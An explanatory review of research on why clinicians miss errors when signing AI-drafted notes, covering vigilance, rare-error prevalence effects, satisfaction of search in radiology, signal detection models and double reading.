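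Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they watch. One theory is that continuous watching uses up mental resources faster than they recover, so the watcher becomes less able to tell a signal from the background. Signal detection theory calls this a loss of sensitivity. Another is that the mind wanders, and during those lapses the watcher doesn't respond to anything. A third is that the watcher sees as well as before but demands more evidence before reporting a signal, which signal detection theory calls a stricter criterion.

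Under the third theory, the criterion may move because people at first overestimate how often signals will appear, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Craig found support for this in a 1978 analysis of 30 published studies. On this view, part of the vigilance decrement is the prevalence effect, which develops as people learn how rare the signals are.

Evidence for a real loss of sensitivity is harder to interpret. In 1995, See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions and found a decline in sensitivity in most of them. But people in these experiments often raise almost no false alarms. If they become stricter, their detections fall while their false alarms can barely fall, and the standard formulas can then show a loss of sensitivity that didn't happen. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani used a method designed to separate the three explanations and found evidence for all of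 them. Other researchers applied the same method to a larger dataset and found lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover every case.

### Why reviewing notes is different

A draft stays on the screen until the clinician signs it, whereas Mackworth's double step was over in a moment and couldn't be seen again. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline over a watch when the signals remain in view. Clinicians also work at their own pace, and patients and phone calls interrupt them. Similar interruptions restored performance in Mackworth's experiments. Detection therefore shouldn't decline much over a few two-minute reviews scattered through a clinic day.

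Clearing a long inbox in the evening and working through a list of screening scans are both more like keeping watch. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* notes that radiologists view many screening images in quick succession and that abnormalities can be inconspicuous, both of which tend to steepen the decline in detection over time. It also notes that little research has tested whether performance changes within a single reading session.

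In a 1979 experiment, Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell over time only when people had to compare each sound with a remembered standard and the sounds came quickly. A clinician checking a note without a transcript also compares it with a memory, so may face some of the same risk, but can slow down.

The vigilance decrement is a weak explanation for the misses in Biro's experiment because each physician reviewed only 18 messages. Tiredness at the end of a long day could still matter, but it would come from the day's work rather than the time spent reviewing.

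### Missing what rarely appears

The prevalence effect is a more serious concern because it occurs even when people can look for as long as they like. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts a 2005 visual search task in which Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the effect. The share of targets that people missed was about four times as high when 1% of the images contained a target as when 50% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

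One reason is that people stop looking sooner. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, many of these misses happen when people answer "absent" without inspecting the target. Two experiments by Reed and colleagues, reanalysed in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, show that expectations alone can change how long people look. In each, 22 radiologists read 30 chest X-rays, of which 15 were abnormal. They spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when told that nine of the 30 were abnormal, and 17 to 18 seconds when told that 22 were. However, *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* describes earlier eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays that found no difference in accuracy when radiologists expected more disease and looked for longer.

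The best evidence from clinical practice comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. They added these slowly enough that cancer appeared in only about 1% of the mammograms, up from 0.3%, and no radiologist reported recognising a test case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session of about three hours.

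| Setting | Share of cases with cancer | Cancers missed | False alarms on normal cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were detectable.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, and six of them saw each case, compared with one radiologist in the clinic. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. They acknowledge that the ideal experiment is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer.

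The false alarms allow a rough estimate of how much of the difference a stricter criterion could explain. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, readers as sensitive as the laboratory group would have missed about 17% of the cancers if they had raised false alarms on 20% of normal cases. The radiologists in the clinic missed 30%. Lapses of attention, differences between readers or chance could explain the remaining difference.

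In a 2003 laboratory study of radiologists, Gur and colleagues found that prevalence made no difference to the area under the ROC curve, which reflects how well a reader ranks abnormal cases above normal ones. That area stays the same if readers simply demand more evidence before they report anything, even though they miss more cases. When Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits such a shift in criterion. The 2003 result therefore conflicts with Evans's much less than it first appeared to, since Evans measured misses rather than ranking.

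The effect isn't universal. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013), radiologists searched for three kinds of lesion at once, with prevalence ranging from 2% to 40%. They missed the most common kind most often. Drafts also contain several kinds of error, so the overall error rate may not predict how well a reviewer catches any particular kind.

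Mind-wandering may link the prevalence effect to the vigilance decrement. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the experimenters asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in statistical models that included mind-wandering, prevalence often added little to the prediction of misses.

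The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. If rarity makes the mind wander, people in the 10% group should also have reported more wandering on displays without a target, because they couldn't know in advance which displays had one. The difference on those displays was small and could have been due to chance. Finding a target may instead have prompted people to say they had been concentrating. Dewis and colleagues conclude that prevalence probably has some direct effect as well.

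### A reviewer who makes as few mistakes as possible

Even a reviewer whose attention never lapses should catch a smaller share of errors when they are rare. Signal detection theory shows why, and by how much:

1. Each draft arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer. For sound drafts, suspicion follows a bell curve with an average of 0. For faulty drafts, the curve has the same shape but an average of 2. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages is the sensitivity, written *d′*, so here *d′* = 2.
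2. The reviewer changes a draft if suspicion exceeds a threshold *t*. Let Φ(*z*) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The detection rate is then Φ(2 − *t*), and the share of sound drafts wrongly changed is Φ(−*t*).
3. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are faulty, and suppose that a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad. The best threshold is the level of suspicion at which a draft is as likely to be faulty as sound. Below it, changing the draft would do harm more often than good.
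4. At suspicion *t*, the curve for faulty drafts is e^(2*t* − 2) times as high as the curve for sound ones. The two possibilities are equally likely when *p* × e^(2*t* − 2) = 1 − *p*. Solving for the threshold gives *t* = 1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*)/*p*).

If half the drafts are faulty, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The threshold is therefore 1, and the reviewer catches Φ(1), or 84%, of the errors.

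If 5% of drafts are faulty, the ratio is 19 and its logarithm is 2.94, which puts the threshold at 2.47. The reviewer then catches Φ(−0.47), or 32%, of the faulty drafts. If 1% are faulty, the ratio is 99, its logarithm is 4.60 and the threshold is 3.30, so the reviewer catches Φ(−1.30), or 10%.

This reviewer is as skilled and attentive when 1% of drafts contain errors as when 50% do. But when nearly every draft is sound, even a moderately suspicious one is probably sound, so changing it would usually be a mistake.

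Treating the two mistakes as equally bad is unrealistic in medicine. Suppose a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. This multiplies the left side of the equation in step 4 by 20, so the threshold becomes *t* = 1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*)/(20*p*)). If 5% of drafts are faulty, the ratio inside the logarithm is 0.95, the threshold drops to 0.97, and the detection rate returns to Φ(1.03), or 85%.

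| Faulty drafts | Harm of a miss | Errors caught | Missed errors per 1,000 drafts | False alarms per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 84% | 79 | 79 |
| 5% | Same | 32% | 34 | 6 |
| 1% | Same | 10% | 9 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 20 times | 85% | 8 | 157 |
| 1% | 20 times | 58% | 4 | 36 |

The higher detection rate at 5% comes with 157 needless changes per 1,000 drafts instead of 6. A clinician with a full inbox may not accept that, particularly because they spend the time checking while the patient suffers the harm from a missed error. There is also some evidence that people adjust less to stakes than to frequency. In the visual search experiments reported in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, higher rewards for finding rare targets improved detection, but prevalence had the stronger influence when the two conflicted.

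A sensitivity of 2 may also be too high. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which corresponds to a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.1. At that sensitivity, a reviewer who made the fewest total mistakes, counting misses and false alarms equally, would catch 71% of errors when half the drafts are faulty but only 2% when 5% are.

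The same *d′* gives a detection rate of about 28% for Biro's experiment, where four of the 18 drafts were faulty. The physicians caught about a third. The match may be a coincidence, since judging teaching videos is not much like answering patients, and Biro's physicians didn't know the error rate. But the calculation shows that a low detection rate doesn't necessarily mean careless reading.

The proofreading experiments may overstate how many errors reviewers catch in practice, because at least half of their documents usually contained an error. When Shen and colleagues checked 800 consecutive emergency radiology reports, the error rate was 14.6%. Under the model, a reviewer with a *d′* of 2 who weighs misses and false alarms equally would catch 84% of errors when half the documents are faulty, but about 55% when 14.6% are.

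### When a better tool lets fewer errors through

In the model with equal costs, when a tool's share of faulty drafts falls from 5% to 1%, the reviewer's detection rate falls from 32% to 10%. The share of drafts that are faulty after review still falls, from 3.4% to 0.9%, because the number of errors falls by a factor of five while the share missed rises by a factor of only 1.3.

In general, a better tool lowers the rate of errors left after review if it cuts the share of faulty drafts by a larger factor than the increase in the share of errors that reviewers miss. If the share missed grows by the larger factor, the rate goes up.

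If 5% of drafts are faulty and reviewers miss two-thirds of the errors, 3.3% of signed documents will contain an error. If a new version of the tool lowered the share of faulty drafts to 4%, but reviewers relaxed enough to miss 90% of the errors, that figure would rise to 3.6%. If fewer than 3.3% of drafts were faulty, the new version would be an improvement even if reviewers caught nothing, provided that the errors were no more harmful than before and reviewers didn't add new ones.

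A better tool can raise the residual rate even when the reviewer responds perfectly. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best reviewer in the model is extremely suspicious when 20% of drafts are faulty. When that share falls to 9%, the reviewer becomes less suspicious, and the residual rate rises slightly, from 0.7% to 0.8%. Total harm still falls, because needless changes drop from 338 to 232 per 1,000 drafts. Below 9%, further improvements to the tool reduce the residual rate too.

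*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reaches a less optimistic result from a different model, in which the reviewer decides how long to search a draft. Longer searches find more errors, and the reviewer stops when the expected benefit of another minute no longer justifies the time. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if missed. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 0.85% of drafts are faulty. Above that point, the error rate after review is always 0.85%, however good the tool is.

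Under Lijo's formulas, if a tool improved from 5% to 1% faulty drafts, the reviewer's checking time would fall from about nine minutes to less than one, and the detection rate from 83% to 15%. Just as many errors would still reach the signed documents. That number would fall only if the tool's error rate dropped below 0.85%, at which point the reviewer would no longer be checking drafts.

The models differ because the reviewer in one is limited by how ambiguous the drafts look, and the reviewer in the other is limited by time. Clinicians face both limits. A plausible error in a visit note may be easy to recognise once the clinician opens the transcript, so catching it depends mainly on having time to check. A doubtful diagnosis, however, may stay doubtful no matter how long the clinician looks.

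Both models also assume that the reviewer knows the error rate. In Lijo's model, if a reviewer thinks the tool is ten times more accurate than it is but still checks, they let through ten times as many errors as a well-informed reviewer. Hospital reviewers could easily overestimate accuracy, for instance if a scribe that works well in most clinics makes more mistakes in one specialty.

### Bainbridge's irony

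In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the underlying problem among operators of automated industrial plants. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is working. If the system has worked acceptably for a long time, the operator will not monitor it effectively.

A common remedy for fading attention is to make people record what they see, but Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Reviewers can likewise sign a draft without noticing its errors. Bainbridge also recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, because a system that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is beyond control. Language models hide a fault when they replace an inaudible word with a fluent guess.

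Part of Bainbridge's argument applies less well to clinical sign-off. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that nobody can maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That overstates the laboratory findings, in which detection usually declined only modestly. It also concerns operators who watch continuously, whereas a clinician has to open and approve every document. The stronger point for sign-off is that a long run of good drafts gives the clinician little reason to look hard at the next one. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Anyone who plants errors in drafts has to answer that objection.

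### How rare errors are in AI drafts, and what recent tests show

Whether errors in AI drafts count as rare depends on the unit. In the Fox census, 31% of notes had at least one verified error. But clinicians read notes sentence by sentence, and the rates Asgari and colleagues found work out to about one serious fabrication per 150 sentences. A reviewer could find something to correct in a third of notes and still meet serious fabrications about as rarely as the 1% targets in Wolfe's experiment. Nobody has established which of these rates determines how carefully clinicians check.

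Few researchers have tested either effect with AI output. Lijo tested the checking model on an AI reviewer that compared short briefs with company filings. When told that the drafter made ten times fewer errors than it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. This confirms that a false belief about the error rate can cause a language model to miss errors, but it doesn't show that the same happens in people.

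*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment that varied how often targets appeared to people who label data for AI systems. As targets became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose. In one version, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items contained one. The result supports the prevalence effect but doesn't test it on AI drafts, because the labellers judged the items directly rather than checking an AI's account of them.

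Software developers provide a longer record of people reviewing AI work. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents in 2025. The average reviewer approved 30.5% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second half. Among those with at least 20 reviews, approval rose from 28% in the first tenth to 43% in the last. Reviewers may have become less careful, although their written comments became no less specific. The agents may also have improved, or the reviewers may have learned which code was safe to accept. Yu and colleagues didn't measure how many faults the reviewers missed.

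The nearest evidence for clinicians is a survey, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (October 2026), in which clinicians who used generative AI for documentation reported verifying an average of 70% of its output. They reported checking more of it if they had found errors before, and less if they trusted the tools more. Both models predict this pattern if people adjust their checking to the error rate they expect. But the causation could also run the other way, because clinicians who check more of the text will find more errors.

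An experiment could settle much of this by giving two groups of clinicians the same faulty drafts, hidden among many sound drafts for one group and few for the other, and recording the time and position of every miss. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published experiment of this kind with AI drafts in medicine.

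## Finding one error and missing the next

Faulty drafts often contain more than one error. In the Fox census, the faulty notes averaged about 1.5 distinct errors each. Research on X-rays suggests that finding one error can make a reviewer less likely to find the next.

Satisfaction of search is radiologists' term for the tendency to miss another abnormality after finding one. Tuddenham proposed in 1962 that radiologists stop looking too soon because finding an abnormality satisfies them that they understand the image. According to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), these misses can account for up to a third of certain reading errors in radiology.

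### The same abnormality with and without a nodule

Nobody tested the idea in a laboratory for almost three decades. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, took X-rays that already showed an abnormality and made a second version of each by adding a simulated nodule, a small round spot, elsewhere in the image. They compared how well radiologists detected the original abnormality in the two versions, ignoring their answers about the nodule. The original abnormality was identical in both, so the nodule was the only thing in the image that could explain a difference.

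Radiologists were less accurate on the original abnormalities when the nodule was present (p = 0.025 for the area under the ROC curve). A later study reanalysed this experiment and a repeat from 2000, using the radiologists' confidence ratings to count detections at stricter and more lenient cut-offs. Midway between the strictest and most lenient cut-offs, radiologists detected 52.0% of the abnormalities without the nodule and 45.4% with it.

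### Looked at and still missed

Kundel and Nodine, who tracked radiologists' eye movements, sorted misses into three kinds:

- The radiologist never looks at the abnormality.
- The radiologist looks at it, but too briefly to recognise it.
- The radiologist looks for long enough to recognise it, but dismisses it as harmless or normal.

Adamo and colleagues report that, in chest and abdominal images, failing to look at a second abnormality contributes little to radiologists' tendency to miss it after finding a first. If they missed it because they had stopped searching, this failure should account for most of the misses.

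In *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search* (1995), Samuel and colleagues recorded the gaze of eight radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists had looked at most of the nodules they missed, but they looked for a long time only when the image contained no other abnormality. This suggests that a second abnormality mainly increases failures of recognition. The original abnormalities made radiologists miss the nodules, but not the other way around, which is the opposite of what Berbaum found. Samuel and colleagues concluded that obvious abnormalities draw attention away from subtle ones.

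Gaze times in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1998) were less clear. Twenty radiologists looked at the abnormalities they missed for an average of 7.80 seconds with a nodule in the image and 7.45 seconds without one, so shorter looks can't explain that result. Gaze time alone also can't show whether the radiologists recognised the abnormalities and dismissed them, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. When Berbaum's team asked radiologists to describe their search aloud, fewer of the misses were deliberate dismissals than the gaze times suggested. A second abnormality therefore most clearly increases failures of recognition, at least in X-rays.

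### Whether people stop too soon

Early tests gave little support to Tuddenham's explanation. Berbaum's team found in 1991 that radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one. In laboratory searches for a letter T among Ls, people rarely stopped immediately after finding the first T.

Psychologists have proposed two other explanations. According to the perceptual-set theory, finding one target prepares people to see similar ones, so they overlook targets that look different. In simulated baggage screening, people missed fewer second targets when the two items were alike, although they still missed some when the items were identical. According to the resource-depletion theory, the first target keeps occupying attention and working memory. People found more second targets when the first one disappeared from the screen as soon as they found it, which supports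 this theory.

Each theory explains only some of the results, so many psychologists prefer the name "subsequent search misses", which describes the error without assuming that anyone felt satisfied.

An experiment published in August 2026 gives the original explanation new support. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, argue that total viewing time is a poor test because it includes the time people spend examining and reporting the first target. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and made three versions of each scene, with an obvious face, a faint face, or both. Each person saw only one version of each scene.

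| Participants | Faint face found when alone | Faint face found alongside an obvious one |
|---|---|---|
| 60 lay people | 58.3% | 48.1% |
| 18 radiologists | 68.5% | 50.0% |

When lay people missed the faint face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was the only face in the scene, but only 12.8 seconds if they had already found an obvious one. People who usually searched longer after a first find also showed a smaller effect, but the correlation was modest (−0.32), so differences in persistence accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between people. The true relationship may be stronger, since each person saw just 12 scenes of each type and individual scores were noisy.

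The study is good evidence that stopping a search early can contribute to these misses, but weaker evidence of how much it contributes in radiology. Participants had an average of 30 seconds per scene, which may have encouraged them to move on. The radiologists were looking for faces in forests, and the study included fewer than half as many of them as the team's sample-size calculation required.

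Hollingworth and colleagues also show why matched images matter. Once lay people had found the obvious face in a scene, they found the faint one 46.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than when it was alone. This count leaves out the scenes in which they found the faint face first, which were probably the easier ones. Allowing for this, the team calculated that people would have found the faint face 55.4% of the time if finding the obvious one first had no effect. About three of the 12 points therefore came from the counting method.

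### Seeing less or reporting less

In the later *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) had 20 radiologists read 64 digital chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. The nodule made the radiologists more reluctant to report anything else (p < 0.001), but it did not significantly change how well they could tell abnormal images from normal ones (p = 0.93) or how long they looked (p = 0.58).

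When a nodule was present, the share of abnormalities that readers reported fell from 34.6% to 29.0% at a cut-off midway between the strictest and most lenient, and false reports of abnormalities other than nodules fell from 11.5% to 7.5%. In signal detection terms, the nodule had made the readers' criterion stricter without reducing their sensitivity. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues likewise found in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* that satisfaction of search lowers both correct and false reports.

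Berbaum's team found both effects when they reanalysed the older experiments, which used film. At the strictest cut-off, detections fell from 44.3% to 38.9% but false alarms did not fall, which points to a real loss of accuracy. The team could not explain why the effect had changed, but suggested that changes in radiology training and practice might have caused it.

A radiologist may leave an abnormality unreported because they apply a stricter criterion for reporting or because they have become less accurate. The result is the same for the patient, but the cause affects the remedy. Encouraging radiologists to report more would offset a stricter criterion but not a loss of accuracy.

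### The gorilla in the lung scan

Radiologists also miss conspicuous things they aren't looking for, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, describes perhaps the best-known study of it in radiology. In 2013, Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung CT images for nodules. One set contained a picture of a gorilla, and 20 of the radiologists didn't notice it.

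Inattentional blindness differs from satisfaction of search, in which, as *How did I miss that?* points out, people miss something they are looking for. It also doesn't depend on having already found something else. A radiologist could miss the gorilla in a scan with no nodules.

The same distinction applies to text. A physician checking only the medicines in a note might miss that it gives the wrong sex for the patient, which would be inattentional blindness. If the physician corrects one wrong dose and then misses another, satisfaction of search may explain it. In *Don't blink*, a written counterpart to the gorilla test, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) asked physicians to interpret four radiology reports, one of which contained either a misplaced examination finding or a quotation from *Doctor Who*. The physicians had no reason to expect either, so the study tests for inattentional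 blindness and can't show whether finding one error makes physicians miss another.

### A misspelt drug and a wrong dose

Suppose an AI scribe's note misspells bisoprolol, a heart drug, as "bisoprolal". Two lines below, it gives the dose of apixaban, which prevents blood clots, as 2.5 mg twice a day, although the physician told the patient to take 5 mg. The error is plausible because both are standard doses, but the lower dose could leave the patient with too little protection against a stroke. The physician corrects the spelling, reads on and signs without noticing the wrong dose.

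Each explanation from the X-ray research suggests a different reason for the miss:

- Early stopping: after making a correction, the physician felt that the note had been checked and skimmed the rest.
- Perceptual set: the physician went on looking for spelling mistakes, and "2.5 mg" has none.
- Resource depletion: the physician was still thinking about the bisoprolol while reading the line about apixaban.
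- Reluctance to report: the dose looked a little low, but after one correction the physician wanted stronger grounds for another.

The physician might have missed the wrong dose even without the spelling mistake. In a hypothetical group of 100 physicians, 33 would catch the wrong dose when the drug name is spelt correctly, and 23 when it is misspelt. Of the 77 who miss the dose in the misspelt version, about 67 would have missed it anyway. An observer who attributed all 77 misses to the misspelling would greatly overestimate its effect.

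In Biro's experiment, some physicians edited a flawed reply but left the error in. This looks like satisfaction of search, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the same replies without the edited passages. Those passages also may not have contained errors.

### What proofreading and code review show

The closest evidence comes from studies of proofreading. In an undergraduate thesis, *Visual Search Array Structure and Satisfaction of Search Errors*, Gloskey (2018) tracked people's eyes as they looked for misspelt words among correctly spelt ones. After finding an easy misspelling, people searched less thoroughly and were less likely to find a difficult one. It made no difference whether the words were in a line or scattered across the screen. *Eye Movements Reveal Satisfaction of Search Effects in Proofreading* (2019) also used eye tracking to study this effect.

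The effect does seem to occur with written words. But spotting a misspelling among unrelated words is more like searching an image than checking a note, because the reader doesn't have to follow an argument or compare a dose with what a doctor said.

Evidence from software supports this idea less. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, asked 85 developers to review code containing two kinds of bug. Some could see an earlier reviewer's comment about one kind. These developers found the other kind as often as developers who saw no comment, although the researchers had expected them to overlook it. When the comment was about a bug that reviewers don't normally consider, it helped developers find another example of the same bug.

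This is only an indirect test, because another person had found the first bug. A developer who reads about a bug in someone else's comment hasn't spent effort finding it and doesn't feel that they have already done their job. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) has the same limitation. Its participants reviewed code with planted problems, and some started with a ChatGPT review that already listed the first ones.

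No published study appears to have measured satisfaction of search for factual errors in documents, including AI drafts, so its effect on clinical sign-off is a hypothesis.

The effect may be weaker in drafts than in X-rays. Correcting a misspelling removes it from the page, whereas a nodule stays in the image, and removing the first target helped people in the laboratory. An obvious mistake may also make the reviewer distrust the whole draft and check it more closely, which would fit the pattern in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*. However, an obvious mistake looks very different from a plausible error, and in the X-ray and proofreading studies the obvious target tended to make people miss the subtle one.

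### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could adapt Berbaum's design by preparing four versions of each draft: one with no errors, one with only a misspelt drug name, one with only a wrong dose, and one with both. Each clinician would see only one version of each draft, mixed in with error-free drafts about other patients. Researchers would mainly compare the share of clinicians who correct the dose with and without the misspelling.

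The comparison has to include everyone who saw each version, whether or not they corrected the misspelling. Careful readers are more likely than careless ones to catch either error, so comparing people who corrected the misspelling with people who didn't could make it seem that finding one error helps readers find the next, even if it makes them more likely to miss it.

Other measurements could help distinguish the explanations. If clinicians stop early, they should spend less time on the rest of the draft after correcting the misspelling. If they become reluctant to make changes, both their false alarms and their detections should fall. Replacing the misspelling with another wrong dose would test the perceptual-set theory, which predicts that clinicians would then catch more of the apixaban errors.

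The experiment would need to be much larger than Biro's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 33% to 23%, researchers would need about 310 independent judgements of the dose in drafts with the misspelling and another 310 in drafts without it. Thirty-one clinicians could provide these if each reviewed ten drafts of each kind, but researchers would need more clinicians if some drafts proved much harder than others.

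## Second readers and the value of not seeing the draft

When one reader misses something, a second reader may still find it. In the late 1940s, researchers comparing films for tuberculosis screening found that readers differed from one another more than the types of film did. They recommended that at least two people read every film independently. How much a second reader adds depends on whether they have seen the first reader's answer, and a clinician who signs an AI draft has always seen the AI's answer.

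### Forms of double reading

Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*, reviewed 46 studies and listed the ways in which radiologists combine their readings. Three of them matter most here:

- Independent double reading: both readers interpret the case without seeing each other's result. Screening programmes often follow up a case if either reader finds something.
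- Sequential double reading: the second reader sees the first report, then confirms or changes it.
- Arbitration: when two readers disagree, a third decides. In one variant, the third reader doesn't know what the dispute is about, and their own reading acts as the casting vote.

Signing an AI draft is sequential double reading, with the model as the first reader. The clinician has met the patient and so may know more than a second radiologist would, but still sees the model's version before writing their own.

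Geijer and Geijer most wanted to evaluate sequential reading, because radiologists usually double-read that way in clinical practice. Only two of the 46 studies came close to testing it. In one, a second radiologist disagreed substantially with the first report on 17% of body scans from cancer patients, and doctors changed the treatment in 3%. In the other, the second reader disagreed on 30% of trauma scans, but the disagreements changed care for only 2.3% of patients.

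A Dutch study in the review, by Quekel and colleagues (2001), compared two forms of double reading on the same 100 chest X-rays. Single readers found 33% of the lung cancers. Two independent readers found 46% between them, but their false alarms rose from 8% to 13% of the X-rays without cancer. When two radiologists read together and agreed on one answer, they found only 37%, with no extra false alarms. Discussion seems to have removed most of the gain in detection from adding a second reader.

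Arbitration can recover some of that loss. In a 1978 experiment with chest X-rays, Hessel and colleagues combined the readings of eight radiologists in various ways. The casting-vote method worked best and cut errors by 37%.

Across all 46 studies, the share of reports with a significant discrepancy ranged from 0.4% to 22%. Double reading generally found more abnormalities but also raised more false alarms. It also took a lot of time, an estimated 20% to 25% of working hours in one Norwegian survey, where radiologists double-read about a third of all examinations. Geijer and Geijer suggest reserving double reading for high-risk types of examination.

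### Two readers in breast screening

Breast screening is the best-known use of independent double reading. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may settle disagreements, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

The gain from a second reader can be modest. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* compared single reading with double reading by pairs drawn from eight radiologists. The second reader raised the share of cancers found from 63.9% to 68.6%, and the share of women referred for further tests from 1.24% to 1.36%. This meant 37 more cancers found and 148 more referrals. Two specialised breast radiologists accounted for 25 of the 37, so the gain depended heavily on who the second reader was.

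The discussion after the two readings did little harm in this case. One cancer that the first reader had marked was dismissed. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* describes a study by Healy and colleagues in which consensus review reduced the number of women recalled without affecting cancer detection. Unlike the radiologists in Quekel's joint readings, these readers had committed to their own readings before they talked.

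### Peer review and blinded re-reads

Reviewers who see the first report record fewer disagreements with it than blinded reviewers do, as expected if seeing the report makes a second reader more likely to agree. Only part of the difference is clearly due to blinding.

The largest source of unblinded figures is RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review programme. A radiologist reporting a new scan looks at the patient's previous scan with its report, and scores that report. A score of 1 means agreement, and 4 means that the report missed a diagnosis that radiologists should almost always make. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) collects published results on this scale and adds new ones from a practice in Edmonton, where reviewers disagreed with 12 of 1,705 reports (0.7%).

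Radiologists who re-read scans without seeing the original reports can reach very different conclusions. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes a 2010 study by Abujudeh and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital, in which three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans this way. They had major disagreements with other radiologists' reports in 26% of cases and with their own earlier reports in 32%.

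In *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans* (2015), Guérin, Jamali and colleagues blinded radiologists during ordinary work by slipping 119 head scans back into the next day's list at a Montreal hospital, with the first report removed. The eight neuroradiologists knew that a study was under way but couldn't tell which scans belonged to it. The team expected a discrepancy rate of about 5%, but in 15.1% of cases one report omitted or contradicted a clinically relevant finding in the other.

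| Source of the figures | Second reader saw the first report | Type of scan | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies collected by O'Keeffe and colleagues | Usually | Mixed | 2.9% to 4.4% (0.2% to 3.0% clinically significant) |
| Soffa and colleagues | No | General X-rays | 3% (significant) |
| Guérin and colleagues | No | Head CT | 15.1% (relevant finding) |
| Abujudeh and colleagues | No | Abdominal and pelvic CT | 26% (major) |

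Soffa's result, from Geijer and Geijer's review, shows that independent reading doesn't always produce high disagreement. The rate depends partly on the type of scan, because readers can disagree about far more on an abdominal CT than on a wrist X-ray. RADPEER reviews include many mammograms and plain films, and O'Keeffe's sample had no CT scans.

The definition of a discrepancy explains the Montreal result better than case mix does, however, since head CT normally has among the lowest discrepancy rates. Guérin and colleagues counted any relevant finding that appeared in only one report, such as brain shrinkage in a patient with memory loss, even if it made no difference to treatment. Most of the discrepancies they counted made no such difference.

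A meta-analysis of CT studies found major discrepancies in 12.1% of cases when the second radiologist had not seen the first report, and in 2.0% when they had. The 95% interval for the blinded figure is wide, from 4.4% to 29.4%, and the blinded and unblinded studies also differed in other ways.

Even this sixfold gap overstates the effect of seeing the report, because when two people read independently, either can be wrong. Two readers who each made a major error on 6.5% of scans, and whose errors were unrelated, would disagree on about 12% of them. An unblinded reviewer who caught every error in the first reports would disagree on only 6.5%. The remaining difference, between 6.5% and 2.0%, is still about threefold.

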